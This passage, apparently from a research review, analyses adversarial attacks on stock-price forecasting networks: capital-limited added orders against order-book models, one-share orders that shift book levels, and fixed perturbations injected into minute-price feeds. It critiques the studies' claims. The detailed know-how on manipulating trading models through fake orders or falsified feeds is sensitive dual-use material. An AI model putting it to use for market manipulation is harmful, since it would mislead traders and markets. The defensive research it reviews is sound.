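The capital an attacker spends is closer to a weighted L1 norm than to an L∞ norm, because each added share is weighted by its price. An L∞ bound would have ignored that a share of Nvidia cost about twenty times as much as a share of Ford. Under a capital limit, the attacker may put the whole budget into one large order or divide it among many small ones. Goldblum and colleagues saw no natural way to draw random starting points from the set of affordable orders and no unique way to project back onto it, so they varied the step length at random instead.

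### Accuracy under attack

The table gives each model's accuracy on unaltered data, the change in accuracy after random and after computed orders, and the average capital and relative size of the computed orders.

| Stock | Model | Accuracy (%) | Random orders (points) | Computed orders (points) | Capital | Relative size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.66 | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 | 0.4 |
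| Ford | Multilayer | 36.56 | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 | 0.4 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.40 | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 | under 0.1 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.41 | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 | 0.6 |
| General Electric | Multilayer | 36.87 | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 | 0.4 |
| General Electric | LSTM | 35.65 | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 | under 0.1 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.15 | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 | 2.5 |
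| Nvidia | Multilayer | 35.69 | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.11 | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 | under 0.1 |

On Ford stock, the multilayer network's accuracy fell from 36.56 to 7.22 percent. The attack targets only correct predictions, so dividing the loss in accuracy by the original accuracy gives the share of them that it overturned. That share is 80 percent for the multilayer network, 52 percent for the linear model and 40 percent for the LSTM. The multilayer network was more accurate than the linear model on every stock, but it lost more accuracy to cheaper perturbations.

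The random orders were worth more than $2 million in every case, and they lowered no model's accuracy by more than 3.44 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to noise but not to cleverly placed orders. The results support the claim about cleverly placed orders well, but the claim about noise is doubtful. If random orders scrambled every prediction of a three-class model, about a third would still be right by luck, so the accuracy of a model that starts at 36.56 percent could fall by only about three points. The multilayer network for Ford ended at 33.12 percent and the LSTM for General Electric at 33.01 percent, both about chance level. Random orders may therefore have removed all of these two models' predictive ability. The share of predictions that changed would have been a better measure of robustness to noise.

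The computed orders, however, pushed accuracy far below chance, which requires selectively turning correct predictions into wrong ones. On Ford, they did so with about one-eightieth of the capital.

### Why Nvidia resisted

Nvidia traded at around $180 a share and Ford at around $9, so the $100,000 budget covers about 550 Nvidia shares or about 11,000 Ford shares. Nvidia's trading volume was roughly a fifth of Ford's.

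The attack on the multilayer network used about 2,700 Ford shares on average, or 0.4 percent of the book, and about 275 Nvidia shares, or 2.4 percent. A single share, the smallest possible change, therefore moves Nvidia's average much further than Ford's. The gradient method computes fractional orders and then rounds them, and for Nvidia the rounding is so coarse that the orders no longer have the intended effect.

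Goldblum and colleagues infer that price forecasts for expensive, thinly traded stocks are more robust in general, at least with this kind of input. The experiment supports the narrower claim that optimizing fractional orders and then rounding them works poorly on such stocks. A search over whole-share orders might find combinations that rounding misses. The researchers also chose the $100,000 budget, and a trading firm could afford far more.

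### Perturbations computed in advance

Goldblum and colleagues don't regard the first attack as a real security threat, because it relies on three things that no attacker would have. It needs the correct class, which depends on what the market does in the next ten seconds. It also needs the later snapshots in the minute, which it uses to choose its earliest orders, and the victim's parameters.

Their second experiment removes these advantages with a universal perturbation, which fixes in advance how many shares to add at each level and each moment of the minute. The same plan can be applied to any order book because it refers to levels, not dollar prices. The researchers computed it on training data to push predictions toward one chosen class, usually with a penalty on relative size, and applied it unchanged to the test data. They count a success when the perturbation changes a correct prediction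 of another class to the chosen class.

For Ford, they computed one perturbation on a linear model and one on a multilayer network, and tried each on all three types of model:

| Attacked model | Fooled by the linear model's perturbation | Relative size | Fooled by the multilayer network's perturbation | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 1.0% | 11.9% | 0.8% |
| Multilayer | 23.8% | 1.1% | 36.1% | 0.8% |
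| LSTM | 31.2% | 0.9% | 40.5% | 0.8% |

The penalty reduced the perturbation's relative size from 3.8 percent to 0.9 percent, while the number of inputs on which it fooled the attacked model fell only from 157 to 123, out of 341.

These rates show that an attacker does not need the victim's parameters, but the attacker benefited from all the models using the same size-weighted average, one-minute window and stock. Zeng and colleagues list transfer as a way to manipulate proprietary trading agents. A proprietary model would probably have different inputs and training data, and the experiment did not vary either. It also had no control with random orders of the same size, which would show how often a near-chance model switches to the chosen class anyway.

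The perturbations have an interpretable pattern. To make a model predict a fall, the attacker adds sell orders, then buy orders, then sell orders again. Goldblum and colleagues describe this in one place as faking downward momentum and in another as creating a local extreme from which the model predicts a return to the mean. The formula for the average supports the second explanation, because sell orders raise the average and buy orders lower it. The minute therefore ends with the average pushed up, and the model predicts that it will fall back.

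If the attacker then cancelled the last sell orders, the average in the altered book would fall, as predicted. The experiment counts the prediction as an error because it takes its labels from the recorded book, which doesn't include the added orders. Someone who traded on the forecast would still lose money if no actual price had moved.

### Was the LSTM's resistance gradient masking?

The LSTM resisted the first attack better than the other two models on Ford data, but the precomputed perturbations fooled it most often. Goldblum and colleagues take this as a sign of gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist but misleading gradients keep the attack from finding them.

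*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists black-box attacks outperforming white-box attacks as one symptom of masking in image classifiers. This should not happen, because an attacker who knows the parameters can do everything an attacker without them can. On Ford, the white-box attack overturned 40.2 percent of the LSTM's correct predictions, and the multilayer network's perturbation changed 40.5 percent of those outside the chosen class. The white-box attack should have done much better, because it could tailor its orders to each input and accept either wrong class, while the perturbation was fixed and aimed at one class.

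However, the successful white-box orders against the LSTM had a relative size below 0.1 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for the transferred orders. This difference weakens the comparison, but probably not by much. In the first attack on the multilayer network, a relative size of 0.4 percent required about $24,000, so 0.8 percent would require roughly $48,000. The white-box attack had a budget of $100,000 and could probably have afforded the same orders, but its gradients did not lead to them.

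The claim that the LSTM is the easiest model to fool has less support. With about 340 inputs per model, each rate has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points. The LSTM's rate is higher than the multilayer network's by 7.5 points for one perturbation and 4.4 for the other, and the smaller gap could easily be chance. Even without this ranking, the transfer results support the case for masking, which requires only evidence that the LSTM was no more robust than the multilayer network.

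Research on speech offers independent support. Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, studied networks that classify six-second recordings by the speaker's sex, emotion or identity. In their LSTM network, the gradient was close to zero over the first 60,000 of 96,000 audio samples, so they computed perturbations on a convolutional substitute and applied them to both networks. In the emotion task, the convolutional network's error rose from 15 to 42.5 percent and the LSTM's from 16 to 48 percent. The LSTM's error hardly changed under small perturbations but rose steeply once the perturbations passed a certain size. A gradient computed where the error is flat does not show that steep rise. The same pattern would explain why Goldblum's LSTM withstood small orders but not larger ones.

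Fading gradients alone are a weaker explanation for the trading model than for the speech model, because an early order can stay in the book until the end of the minute and affect the newest snapshots too, whereas an early audio sample affects the LSTM only at the start. Even if the LSTM forgets the start of the minute, the attacker still has a usable gradient for that order. Saturated gates may also have contributed.

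Masking is the most plausible explanation for the results, but Goldblum and colleagues did not test it directly. They could have given the white-box attack an unlimited budget, which should raise its success rate to nearly 100 percent unless the gradients are misleading. They could also have tried many random sets of orders on each input, since they reported only the average effect of random orders in their noise test. Or they could have started the white-box attack on the LSTM from the perturbation computed for the multilayer network.

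### From recorded minutes to a live market

In the simulation, no other trader responds to the added orders. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, call this a key weakness of testing on replayed market data, because a strategy can exploit conditions that would disappear if the market adapted.

The missing market response could be large. Eisler, Bouchaud and Kockelkoren (2009), in *The price impact of order book events*, analyzed 14 Nasdaq stocks over 53 trading days in 2008 and found that limit orders at the best prices moved the price nearly as much as market orders did. Their result does not cover orders further from the best prices, where at least one of Goldblum's perturbations placed most of its shares. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* reports that in cryptocurrency markets the effect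 fades quickly with distance but does not disappear. Other traders' responses could help the attacker by moving the price in the desired direction, but they could also disrupt the sequence of averages the perturbation depends on, or fill the attacker's orders at a loss. The average cost of under a dollar is therefore the result least likely to hold in a live market.

Speed is a further problem. Nehemya and colleagues object that the book can change completely before the attacker's orders are in place, so the method suits only stocks with low trading volume. A universal perturbation partly avoids this problem, since the attacker computes it beforehand and it specifies levels rather than prices. But the orders still take time to reach the exchange. If the best prices shift on the way, an order meant for the third buy level at $9.97 ends up at the second or fourth level. The simulation places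 every order exactly where and when planned. In Goldblum's results, however, low volume combined with a high price made the attack fail on Nvidia. If both points hold, the most exposed stocks are low-priced ones whose books hold many shares but change slowly.

A model with an accuracy of 36 percent may also be unusually easy to fool. Such a model often gives its three classes similar probabilities, say 36, 33 and 31 percent, so a slight shift can change the predicted class. Goldblum and colleagues did not give their models a rule for executing trades, so their results cover wrong predictions rather than bad trades. They also did not test any defenses.

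None of the three models is convolutional, and each receives only one number per snapshot, an average that hides most of what an attacker could change in the input to a model like DeepLOB. The attack could also add shares only at prices that already had orders, which rules out orders at empty prices like those in the example by Wu and colleagues.

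## Minimum-size orders and the layout of the model's input

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at J.P. Morgan tested how forecasts change when minimum-size orders appear at prices with no existing orders. As in their four-share example, such orders barely change supply or demand but rearrange the model's input.

### How one share shifts the levels

In the usual layout, column k holds the k-th best price on one side of the book and the number of shares waiting there. Suppose 500 shares are for sale at $10.01, 300 at $10.03 and 800 at $10.04, and somebody offers a single share at $10.02:

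| | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 at $10.01 | 300 at $10.03 | 800 at $10.04 |
| After | 500 at $10.01 | 1 at $10.02 | 300 at $10.03 |

The new share becomes the second level and pushes the levels behind it back one place. The second size falls from 300 to 1 and the third from 800 to 300. The 800 shares at $10.04 are still for sale, but they no longer appear in the three-level list. *How Robust are Limit Order Book Representations under Data Perturbation?*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021), gives an example with ten levels on each side, in which ten one-share orders push about half of the original levels out of view.

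The one-share order ties up only $10.02 but changes the sizes in the three-level book by 799 in the L1 norm and 500 in the L∞ norm. If sizes have a standard deviation of 1,500 shares, the largest change is 0.33 in normalised units, so a bound of ε = 0.05 excludes this order. The same bound permits 75 extra shares at each of the three original prices, which would take $2,256. A $20 limit on the attacker's capital permits the one-share order, but at the original prices it allows only one extra share, a normalised change of 0.0007. A model that withstands every perturbation within ε = 0.05 may therefore still fail against this order.

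Wu and colleagues also argue that the level layout breaks two assumptions of neural networks. The first is that a given column always describes the same thing. In this layout, a waiting order can move to another column even though no one has changed the order. The second assumption, specific to convolution, is that neighboring columns are equally far apart. A filter that covers the second and third levels applies the same weights whether their prices differ by one tick or by five.

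### Layouts with one column per price

The group's first alternative, the moving window, gives every price its own column, including prices with no orders. It covers a fixed number of ticks on either side of the current mid-price and records only sizes, positive for sell orders and negative for buy orders. All snapshots in one input use the same range of prices, so an order keeps the same column while it remains in the book. The second alternative, market depth, replaces each size with the running total from the best price outward.

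For the prices from $10.01 to $10.04, the added share has these effects:

| Layout | Sizes before | Sizes after | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 500, 300, 800 | 500, 1, 300 | 799 |
| Moving window | 500, 0, 300, 800 | 500, 1, 300, 800 | 1 |
| Market depth | 500, 500, 800, 1,600 | 500, 501, 801, 1,601 | 3 |

In the moving-window layout, the total change to the input equals the number of shares added, so a bound on the norm and a limit on capital allow much the same attacks. The market-depth layout counts each share in the column for its price and in every column farther out, so orders near the best price have more influence.

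A small change in the order book can cause a large change in either layout. If the seller of the 300 shares moves them from $10.03 to $10.02, the level layout changes by one cent in one entry. The moving window changes by 600, because 300 shares leave one column and appear in another. Market depth, which Wu and colleagues introduced to soften the effect of such price changes, changes by 300.

Both new layouts also depend on the mid-price, which a small order can move. If the best bid is $9.97 and the best ask is $10.01, the mid-price is $9.99. One share offered at $9.99 lowers it to $9.98, which shifts every waiting order by one column in every snapshot of the input. The experiment did not cover this case, because Wu and colleagues placed all their orders behind the best prices so that the mid-price, and therefore the correct labels, would not change.

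### The test on Helsinki stocks

The experiment used FI-2010, which *Benchmark Dataset for Mid-Price Forecasting of Limit Order Book Data* (Ntakaris, Magris and colleagues, 2017) describes as the first public benchmark of its kind. It covers five companies on the Helsinki exchange from 1 to 14 June 2010, with about four million order events, ten levels on each side of the book and a tick of one cent. The public files contain only normalised values, so that nobody can reconstruct the exchange's original data. *Multi-Horizon Forecasting for Limit Order Books* (2021) criticizes the dataset as limited in scope and size.

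Wu and colleagues trained each model on unaltered data to predict from the ten latest snapshots whether the mid-price would rise, fall or stay within 0.2 percent of its current value. They then tested each model on the original books and on books in which one-share orders filled the empty prices on the sell side, the buy side or both.

These orders follow a fixed rule that nobody optimized against a model, so they are the same for every model. Wu and colleagues call the orders adversarial but explicitly distinguish them from perturbations computed for individual inputs. An attacker who chose which gaps to fill might do the same damage with fewer orders or steer the forecast in a chosen direction.

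The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. For the two new layouts, it gives only one figure because the added orders never changed a model's accuracy by more than 0.02 percentage points.

| Model | Level, no orders | Level, sell side | Level, buy side | Level, both sides | Moving window | Market depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 53.0 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 49.4 | 59.6 | 54.2 |
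| Multilayer | 60.1 | 55.8 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 69.5 | 71.3 |
| LSTM | 70.7 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 57.8 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| DeepLOB | 77.3 | 69.0 | 63.9 | 51.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Temporal convolutional network | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 77.8 | 78.8 |

With the level layout, DeepLOB, the most accurate model, lost the most accuracy. Orders on both sides lowered its accuracy by 26 points, compared with 13 for the plain LSTM. The workshop paper reports that 47 percent of the test examples are "stationary", so a model that always gave that answer would score 47 percent. DeepLOB's advantage over that baseline shrank from about 30 points to 4, and the LSTM's from about 24 to 11.

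In the workshop paper, DeepLOB did even worse under the same orders, with 47.5 percent accuracy and a 22.2 percent F-score. (The later paper's text repeats these figures, but its table gives 51.4 and 39.6 percent.) DeepLOB classified almost every example as "stationary", so a program that trades only on predicted rises and falls would have stopped trading. It would have missed opportunities, but the orders would not have tricked it into buying or selling.

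Wu and colleagues suggest that DeepLOB was affected most because its filters assume equal spacing and because complex models overfit. The experiment cannot settle this, since no convolutional network was tested on both kinds of layout. The group considered DeepLOB incompatible with the new layouts and replaced it with a temporal convolutional network, which applies its filters only to present and past snapshots. The three models tested on every layout provide better evidence for the new ones. The LSTM, for example, lost 13 points with the level layout but none with market depth, and its accuracy on unaltered data was almost seven points higher with market depth.

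The near-perfect robustness of the new layouts follows almost directly from their design. One share in a column that normally holds hundreds or thousands is a tiny change that few models would react to. The result shows that these layouts remove the level shift, but it gives no information about larger orders or orders computed from the model's gradient.

### Ordered fuzzy numbers on the Warsaw exchange

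Marszałek and Burczyński (2024), in *Modeling of limit order book data with ordered fuzzy numbers*, later repeated the comparison with a different layout and far more data. They used every order-book update from 2017 for the five largest companies on the Warsaw exchange, almost 79 million snapshots. They trained DeepLOB on the first nine months and tested it on the last three.

An ordered fuzzy number is a pair of continuous functions defined between 0 and 1. Here one function gives the number of shares a trader could buy at once while keeping the average price within a given distance of the mid-price, and the other gives the number a trader could sell. For example, in one snapshot of the company KGHM, a trader could buy 30,000 shares at an average of 94.97 when the mid-price was 94.52, a cost of about 0.5 percent. Marszałek and Burczyński evaluate both functions at ten costs between 0.1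 and 3.5 percent. With the corresponding prices, this makes 40 numbers, as many as in a ten-level snapshot, so an unmodified DeepLOB can take them as input.

Like market depth, the fuzzy-number layout adds up shares from the best price outward. It also includes every order within 10 percent of the mid-price, so a new order cannot push an old one out of the input. In one example book, with volumes counted in millions of shares, adding one share at each of the eight empty prices changed the level layout by a Euclidean distance of 0.22 and the fuzzy-number layout by 0.02.

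Marszałek and Burczyński varied the share of empty prices that they filled. Averaged over the five stocks, DeepLOB's accuracy at a horizon of 20 events was:

| Empty prices filled | Level layout (%) | Fuzzy numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| 1% | 55.1 | 65.2 |
| 5% | 47.8 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 45.2 | 63.5 |
| 25% | 42.5 | 61.9 |
| 50% | 41.7 | 61.1 |

The classes in this test are roughly balanced, so guessing would score about a third. The first few orders do most of the damage. In a book with eight gaps, filling 1 percent of them means adding one share in about every twelve snapshots, which alters four snapshots in an input of 50.

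The effect also varied widely between stocks. At 1 percent, KGHM lost 17 points with the level layout, while the banking group PKO BP and the insurer PZU lost less than two, probably because they had fewer gaps to fill. Level shifts need empty prices between occupied ones, which are common only where the tick is small relative to the stock's price.

This study also tested a convolutional network and an LSTM on KGHM with both layouts, a comparison missing from the Helsinki experiment. With the level layout and half the gaps filled, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 65.8 to 47.7 percent at a horizon of 20 events, and the LSTM's fell from 64.4 to 37.0 percent. At 100 events, the convolutional network lost 25 points and the LSTM lost 21. With fuzzy numbers, neither model lost more than three points at either horizon. Because the LSTM also lost accuracy with the level layout but has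 no convolutional filters, unequal spacing under such filters can't be the main cause. Both models depend on each column keeping its meaning.

The fuzzy-number layout did little or no harm to performance on unaltered data. DeepLOB gained about one point at the shortest horizon, while five other models tested on KGHM lost 0.4 points on average. The layout did not produce the large accuracy gains that Wu and colleagues found with theirs. As in the Helsinki test, the added orders followed a rule and were not optimized against the model.

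### What newer models use

Schaurecker and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that most recent deep-learning models still use snapshots of the sizes at selected price levels as input. Gu and Mandic's model (November 2026) keeps the ten levels on each side as a separate dimension of the input. Its learned weights depend on the level's number, so it applies different weights to an order that moves from the second level to the third. *FlowLOB* (2026), a model that generates artificial order books, also uses the ten best levels but records prices as gaps in ticks. The single share at $10.02 would still shift the sizes in this layout and change the first gap from two ticks to one.

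Other models take order flow as input, which is the change in each level since the previous snapshot. Lucchese, Pakkanen and Veraart (2022), in *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets*, point out that this input is also fragile when organized by level. By the usual definition, if the price at a sell level falls, all the shares now offered at that level count as new supply. In the worked example, the added share would count as 1 new share at the second level and 300 at the third. Abolghasemi, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *StochLOB*, use order flow from several levels and train their model to handle sudden jumps in it. They tested its stability in turbulent periods but not against added orders.

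Lucchese and colleagues independently developed a layout much like the moving window. They divide all sizes by the largest size in the input, which creates a different weakness. If the largest size is 800 shares, an order for 8,000 shares anywhere in the window shrinks every other entry to a tenth of its value. That order would require far more capital than a one-share order but might never trade.

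Two models from October 2026 also give every price its own column. *OrderFlowDiT* (2026) uses a grid of 10,001 prices one tick apart, and *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller grid centered on the mid-price. Both prevent level shifts but then take logarithms of the sizes, which restores some of the influence of tiny orders. Chen and colleagues replace a size Q with log(1 + Q), apart from its sign. Adding one share at an empty price raises that entry from 0 to 0.69, about as much as doubling a queue of 500 shares.

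## One fixed perturbation added to a minute-price feed

An attacker who controls a trading program's data feed does not need to place any orders, so the attack ties up no capital and no order can fill at a loss. In *When Bots Take Over the Stock Market* (2020), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues tested such an attack on models that forecast from one-minute stock prices. They published the final version in 2021 as *Taking Over the Stock Market*.

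### From 25 prices to 17 features

Each forecast starts from 25 closing prices, one per minute. The preprocessing divides them into five blocks of five minutes and computes three numbers for each block:

- the log return, which is the logarithm of the block's average price divided by the previous block's average
- the standard deviation of the five prices
- the slope of the best straight line through them

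If a block's closing prices are $141.00, $141.02, $141.04, $141.06 and $141.08, their average is $141.04, their standard deviation is 2.8 cents and their slope is 2 cents per minute. Adding the hour and minute of the day to the 15 numbers gives 17 features. An earlier trading model, described in *Short-Term Forecasting of Financial Time Series with Deep Neural Networks*, uses nearly the same features with one-minute blocks.

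Nehemya and colleagues trained three networks for each stock. The dense network has five small hidden layers and fewer than 800 weights. The convolutional network's filters cover three consecutive blocks, and the LSTM reads the five blocks in order. In the published code, only the dense network receives the time of day. All three predict "up" or "down", with no class for a stationary price.

### Accuracy on an averaged price

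The models' directional accuracy, the share of forecasts with the correct direction, was between 66 and 68 percent. That is high for stock prices, but the code's definition of "up" makes the task easier than predicting whether the price will rise from its latest value. The label is "up" if the average of the next five closing prices exceeds the average of the last five. If the price in the example stays at $141.08 for the next five minutes, the average rises from $141.04 to $141.08 and "up" is correct, although a trader who bought at $141.08 would have gained nothing.

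*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, measures this effect, which economists call spurious predictability, on a simulated random walk. Changes in a random walk are unpredictable, but when the series was averaged over 21 days, the last daily value correctly predicted the direction of the next average 74 percent of the time.

For five-minute averages, let e₂ to e₅ be the price changes within the last block and e₆ to e₁₀ the changes that follow. Then

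next average − last average = (e₂ + 2e₃ + 3e₄ + 4e₅ + 5e₆ + 4e₇ + 3e₈ + 2e₉ + e₁₀) / 5

The first four changes have already happened when the model makes its forecast. If all nine are independent and equally variable, these four account for 30/85 of the variance, or 35 percent. With normally distributed changes, a rule that predicts "up" whenever the last price is above its block's average is right with probability

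½ + arcsin(√(30/85)) / π ≈ 70%

The same calculation for 21 days gives the simulated 74 percent. A rule that looks only at the slope of the last block, one of the 17 features, is right about 68 percent of the time. The reported accuracy is therefore no evidence that the models can forecast anything beyond what averaging makes predictable. *High-Frequency trading strategy based on deep neural networks* reports a similar 64 to 72 percent for one-minute averages, but its strategy compares the predicted average with the last closing price before trading, which removes the advantage that averaging gives.

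### Building the perturbation

The attacker wants a single list of 25 price changes, v, that makes the model predict "up" for almost any window of prices. The attacker can't tailor v to the current window, because they must send the first altered price 24 minutes before the last true price exists. They don't know the correct class either, so Nehemya and colleagues fix the target class in advance and compute v from past prices.

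They measure success by the targeted fooling rate, the share of altered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, whatever the correct answer. The attacker chooses a minimum for this rate and a maximum L2 norm ε for v. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of past windows, about half of which preceded a rise.
2. Add v to a small batch of windows. If the model already predicts "up" for enough of them, go to the next batch.
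3. Otherwise, look for the smallest further change that reaches the minimum rate on this batch, and add it to v.
4. If the norm of v now exceeds ε, shrink v until its norm equals ε.
5. Repeat until v reaches the minimum rate on the whole set.

In step 3, the code backpropagates the gradient through the network and the preprocessing to the 25 prices, so the features always come from an actual series of prices. If the attack changed the 17 features directly, it could produce a combination of slope and standard deviation that no five prices can have.

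Step 4 multiplies every entry by the same factor. If ε is 0.2 percent of the stock's price and v has a norm of 0.25 percent, the factor is 0.8, and a change of 0.05 percent in one minute becomes 0.04 percent. The code sets ε to 0.2 percent and also limits the change in any single minute to 0.075 percent. It computes v from only 120 windows from three trading days.

### Results over six weeks

The main experiment covered Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple. For each stock and model, Nehemya and colleagues computed one perturbation to push predictions toward "up", then applied it unchanged to six later test sets of five trading days each. They compared it with random perturbations of the same average size. The table shows the results in their code, averaged over the three models.

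| Week | "Up" on unaltered prices (%) | "Up" after random changes (%) | "Up" after computed changes (%) | Predictions changed by random changes (%) | Predictions changed by computed changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.7 | 56.7 | 99.3 | 23.7 | 45.6 |
| 2 | 48.5 | 52.2 | 97.6 | 24.3 | 49.1 |
| 3 | 52.7 | 54.0 | 96.9 | 16.3 | 44.2 |
| 4 | 49.4 | 52.2 | 96.4 | 15.4 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 49.0 | 48.2 | 79.6 | 8.4 | 30.8 |
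| 6 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 87.7 | 8.6 | 31.3 |

Over the six weeks, each model's average targeted fooling rate was above 92 percent. Random perturbations altered about one prediction in six (fifth column), which contradicts Nehemya and colleagues' conclusion that random noise does not affect the predictions. These changes went from "up" to "down" roughly as often as the other way, so the share of "up" predictions rose by less than two points on average. The computed perturbation's advantage is that it pushes predictions almost entirely in one direction.

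The fifth week, 2 to 8 February 2018, included several sharp falls in the US market. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to make a falling price look like a rising one with a perturbation computed on normal market data. They also expected the attack to weaken over time, and the results from the first four weeks fit that expectation.

The random perturbations help to separate the effect of a perturbation's age from the effect of market conditions. They are not fitted to any period, so they cannot go out of date, but the share of predictions they changed still fell from 24 percent in the second week to 8 percent in the fifth. The most likely reason is that ordinary price moves grew, so a change of fixed size mattered less. The computed perturbation probably became much less effective in the last two weeks for the same reason. An attacker who scaled it to recent volatility instead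 of price might have avoided some of that decline, though a larger change would also have been easier to notice.

### Fooling rates and error rates

If the perturbation made the model always predict "up", its error rate on a balanced test set would rise only from 33 to 50 percent, because half the forecasts would still be correct. The attacker would nevertheless control every forecast, so judging the attack requires the targeted fooling rate as well as the error rate.

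The paper also reports an "untargeted fooling rate" of about 40 percent. In the code, this is the share of predictions that differ from the model's own predictions on unaltered prices, as in the last two columns of the table. The paper defines it as the share of misclassified inputs, which can't be right. Random perturbations had a rate of 16 to 18 percent, so by that definition random noise would have halved the models' normal error rate of about 33 percent.

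The figures are consistent with that definition. In the second week, the share of "up" predictions rose by 49.1 percentage points and 49.1 percent of predictions changed, so almost every change was from "down" to "up". The paper does not give the error rate under attack, but a lower limit can be calculated from the targeted rate. If a model predicts "up" for 93 percent of a balanced set, at most 50 percent of the set can be correctly labelled "up", so at least 43 percent of all predictions are wrong.

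### Expensive and cheaper stocks

A further test used five stocks in each of three price ranges:

| Price range | Average price | Average change | Change relative to price | Accuracy on unaltered prices | Targeted fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $900 | $1,100 | $0.266 | 0.024% | 66.7% | 91.4% |
| $400 to $650 | $545 | $0.152 | 0.028% | 68.0% | 89.6% |
| $100 to $200 | $141 | $0.036 | 0.026% | 67.3% | 93.9% |

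The attack worked best on the cheapest group of stocks and second best on the most expensive, so its success did not rise or fall steadily with price. Goldblum's attack had failed on Nvidia largely because a single share of an expensive stock was too coarse a unit. An attacker who falsifies prices avoids this problem, and a high price even helps because the one-cent tick is a smaller fraction of it. Nehemya and colleagues recommend testing stocks below $100 next. For a $20 stock, a change of 0.025 percent is half a cent, so rounding to whole cents would distort the perturbation considerably.

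### How small is 0.02 percent?

Nehemya and colleagues describe their perturbations, which are 0.02 percent of the price, as imperceptible. Their size can be compared with how far a price normally moves in a minute. A US trading day has about 390 one-minute prices, as in UCSD's *NASDAQ 100 stock data*. If a stock's daily moves have a standard deviation of 1 percent and its one-minute moves are independent, the standard deviation for one minute is 1% / √390, or about 0.05 percent. For a $141 stock, this is 7 cents, about twice the average perturbation of 3.6 cents.

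The average alteration is thus about half a typical one-minute move, and the largest the code allows in one minute is one and a half times that move. A person looking at a price chart would probably notice nothing. But the models receive only returns, standard deviations and slopes, not the price level, so the price is a poor measure of how much their input changes. Adding 3 cents to all 25 prices would leave every slope and standard deviation unchanged, whereas lowering the early prices of a block and raising the later ones changes its slope.

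An idealized model that follows only the slope of the last block illustrates how large the effect can be. With one-minute moves of 0.05 percent, that slope has a standard deviation of about 0.026 percent per minute. Lowering the block's first two prices by 0.075 percent and raising its last two by the same amount adds 0.045 percent per minute, so the slope is positive in about 96 percent of windows. The L2 norm of this change is 0.15 percent, well within the bound, and the average absolute change over the 25 minutes is 0.012 percent. If volatility doubles, that share of windows falls to about 81 percent.

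These figures are close to the measured rates of 96 to 99 percent in the first four weeks and 80 percent in the fifth. Some of the agreement may be luck, since the volatility is an assumption and the real networks use more than one slope. Still, the calculation makes the result much easier to understand. Although the perturbation is small relative to the price, it is large relative to the signal a model would learn from these labels.

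### Why the perturbation transfers

To test transfer, Nehemya and colleagues computed a perturbation on each model and applied it to the other two. The table gives the targeted fooling rates in percent, and the rates on the original model from their code.

| Stock | Computed on | Dense | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Dense | 94.4 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| IBM | Convolutional | 94.5 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
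| IBM | LSTM | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.8 |
| Apple | Dense | 93.9 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Apple | Convolutional | 93.2 | 93.9 | 93.4 |
| Apple | LSTM | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 |

The network's architecture makes almost no difference. The perturbation computed on IBM's dense network worked slightly better against the other two networks than against the dense one. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which introduced such perturbations for images, also found that they work across networks. But *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey of that research, says this happens especially when the architectures are similar. A dense network and an LSTM are not similar, so something other than architecture is more likely to be the cause here.

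The three models for each stock share the same training windows, labels and 15 features computed from prices. Nehemya and colleagues attribute the transfer to the shared preprocessing, which is plausible. This overlap limits the result in the same way as in Goldblum's transfer test, since a trading firm's private model would rarely share all of these. The experiment is closer to many people running the same popular open-source program, a case Nehemya and colleagues also worry about when they suggest that errors could spread through the market.

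The labels may matter as much as the preprocessing. A model can score well on these labels by following the latest slope, so three competent models would probably all learn that rule whatever their architecture, and a perturbation that raises the slope would then fool them all. A model that read the raw prices but had the same labels might learn it too, in which case changing the preprocessing alone would give little protection. Following the slope would not work for a model trained to predict whether the price will end above its last value, so that model might resist the same perturbation. The experiment changed neither the features nor the labels, so it cannot separate their effects.

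### From one window to a running program

The tests draw windows at random and add v to each one separately. In a running program the windows overlap, so adding v to each would generally require changing the same price by different amounts. Su and colleagues found this conflict very damaging to attacks on other time series. A perturbation that repeated every five minutes would avoid the conflict for a program that makes a forecast every five minutes, but the algorithm does not require v to repeat. The rates above 92 percent therefore apply to single forecasts, not to control of a program over a whole day.

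Nehemya and colleagues also assume that fooling the prediction model is enough to fool the whole trading system, and they did not test an execution rule. *Overreaction as an indicator for momentum in algorithmic trading* (2026) tested several machine-learning strategies on Apple stock and found one-minute data so noisy that momentum signals were hard to trade on. An execution rule might therefore ignore many of the "up" forecasts.

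## Altered daily prices, forecast errors and trading losses

The attack by Nehemya and colleagues ends with a false forecast, but some studies of daily prices also feed the altered forecasts into a simulated trading account. A forecast can become much worse without changing any trades, and even a very small change to a forecast can affect the account's value for years.

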